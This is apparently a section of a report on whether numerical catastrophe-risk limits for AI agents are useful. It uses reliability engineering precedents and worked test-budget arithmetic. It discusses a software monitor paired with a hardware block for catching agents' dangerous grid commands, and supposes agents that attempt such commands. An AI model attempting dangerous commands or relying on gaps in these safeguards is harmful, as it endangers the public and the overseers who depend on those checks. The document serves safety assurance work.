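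Even with better access, a company and its reviewer can be unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is supposed to be easier to measure than risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

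### Whether an unverifiable limit is useful

A critic could call any numerical limit on the probability of AI catastrophe false precision, because a company that wrote "one in a million" would be presenting a guess as a measurement, and nobody could check it.

HSE warned against taking the figure literally when nuclear engineers put the chance of a serious failure at one in a million. It said the figure means that the chance is about 100 times lower than risks people can judge from experience, such as dying in a road accident. The nuclear figure is based on thousands of fault sequences and a great deal of equipment data, so a similar figure for an AI agent deserves less trust.

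However, a limit can be reasonable even if nobody can verify it, because a system's accidents are no more tolerable when the system is hard to test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser requirement would allow more accidents than most people would accept.

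A strict limit can also help engineers see what their design can't rely on. *Design for validation* recommends building systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately. Suppose the agents attempt one dangerous grid command a year, and the chance of a command getting through must stay below one in a million a year. Testing the complete protection would take about 3 million failure-free trials. The company could instead combine a monitor that misses at most 1 in 10,000 dangerous commands with a hardware block that fails at most 1 time in 100. It could test the monitor with 30,000 trials and the block with 300.

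The company would still have to show that the two safeguards fail independently. Independence is more plausible for a physical switch and a software monitor than for two AI models, but showing it requires an engineering argument as well as test results. The company would also have to count dangerous attempts in real use, since tests can't measure how often they will occur.

Partial measurements can be useful even when a complete one is impossible. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying software reliability is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Ashmore accepts that this won't be practical in every case, but warns that a company that could measure reliability and instead only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

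The effect of an unverifiable limit depends on who has the burden of proof. A yearly limit of one in a million amounts to a ban if developers must show by testing alone that their risk is lower, but it will rarely stop anything if regulators must prove that the risk is higher. Regulators have sometimes approved systems they could not fully verify. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, although its head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

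Tests are much better at exposing a large violation than at proving compliance. If a company claims a failure rate of one in a billion per action and the true rate is one in a million, three million realistic test actions have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. A regulator could therefore reject some false claims quickly, but a system that passed could still fail more often than the company claims.

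A regulator could also use the evidence to set how long a service may run. Suppose the agent service has a total risk budget of 1 in 1,000, and its developer has completed a billion realistic test actions without a failure. By the rule of three, the risk per action is at most about three in a billion, so the budget covers some 333,000 actions, which the service would perform in four hours.

The developer would do better to restrict what its agents can do. If it could show that only one action in a million can cause a catastrophe, the service would take two dangerous actions a day. A million failure-free tests of those actions would then support 333 of them in real use, or more than five months of service.
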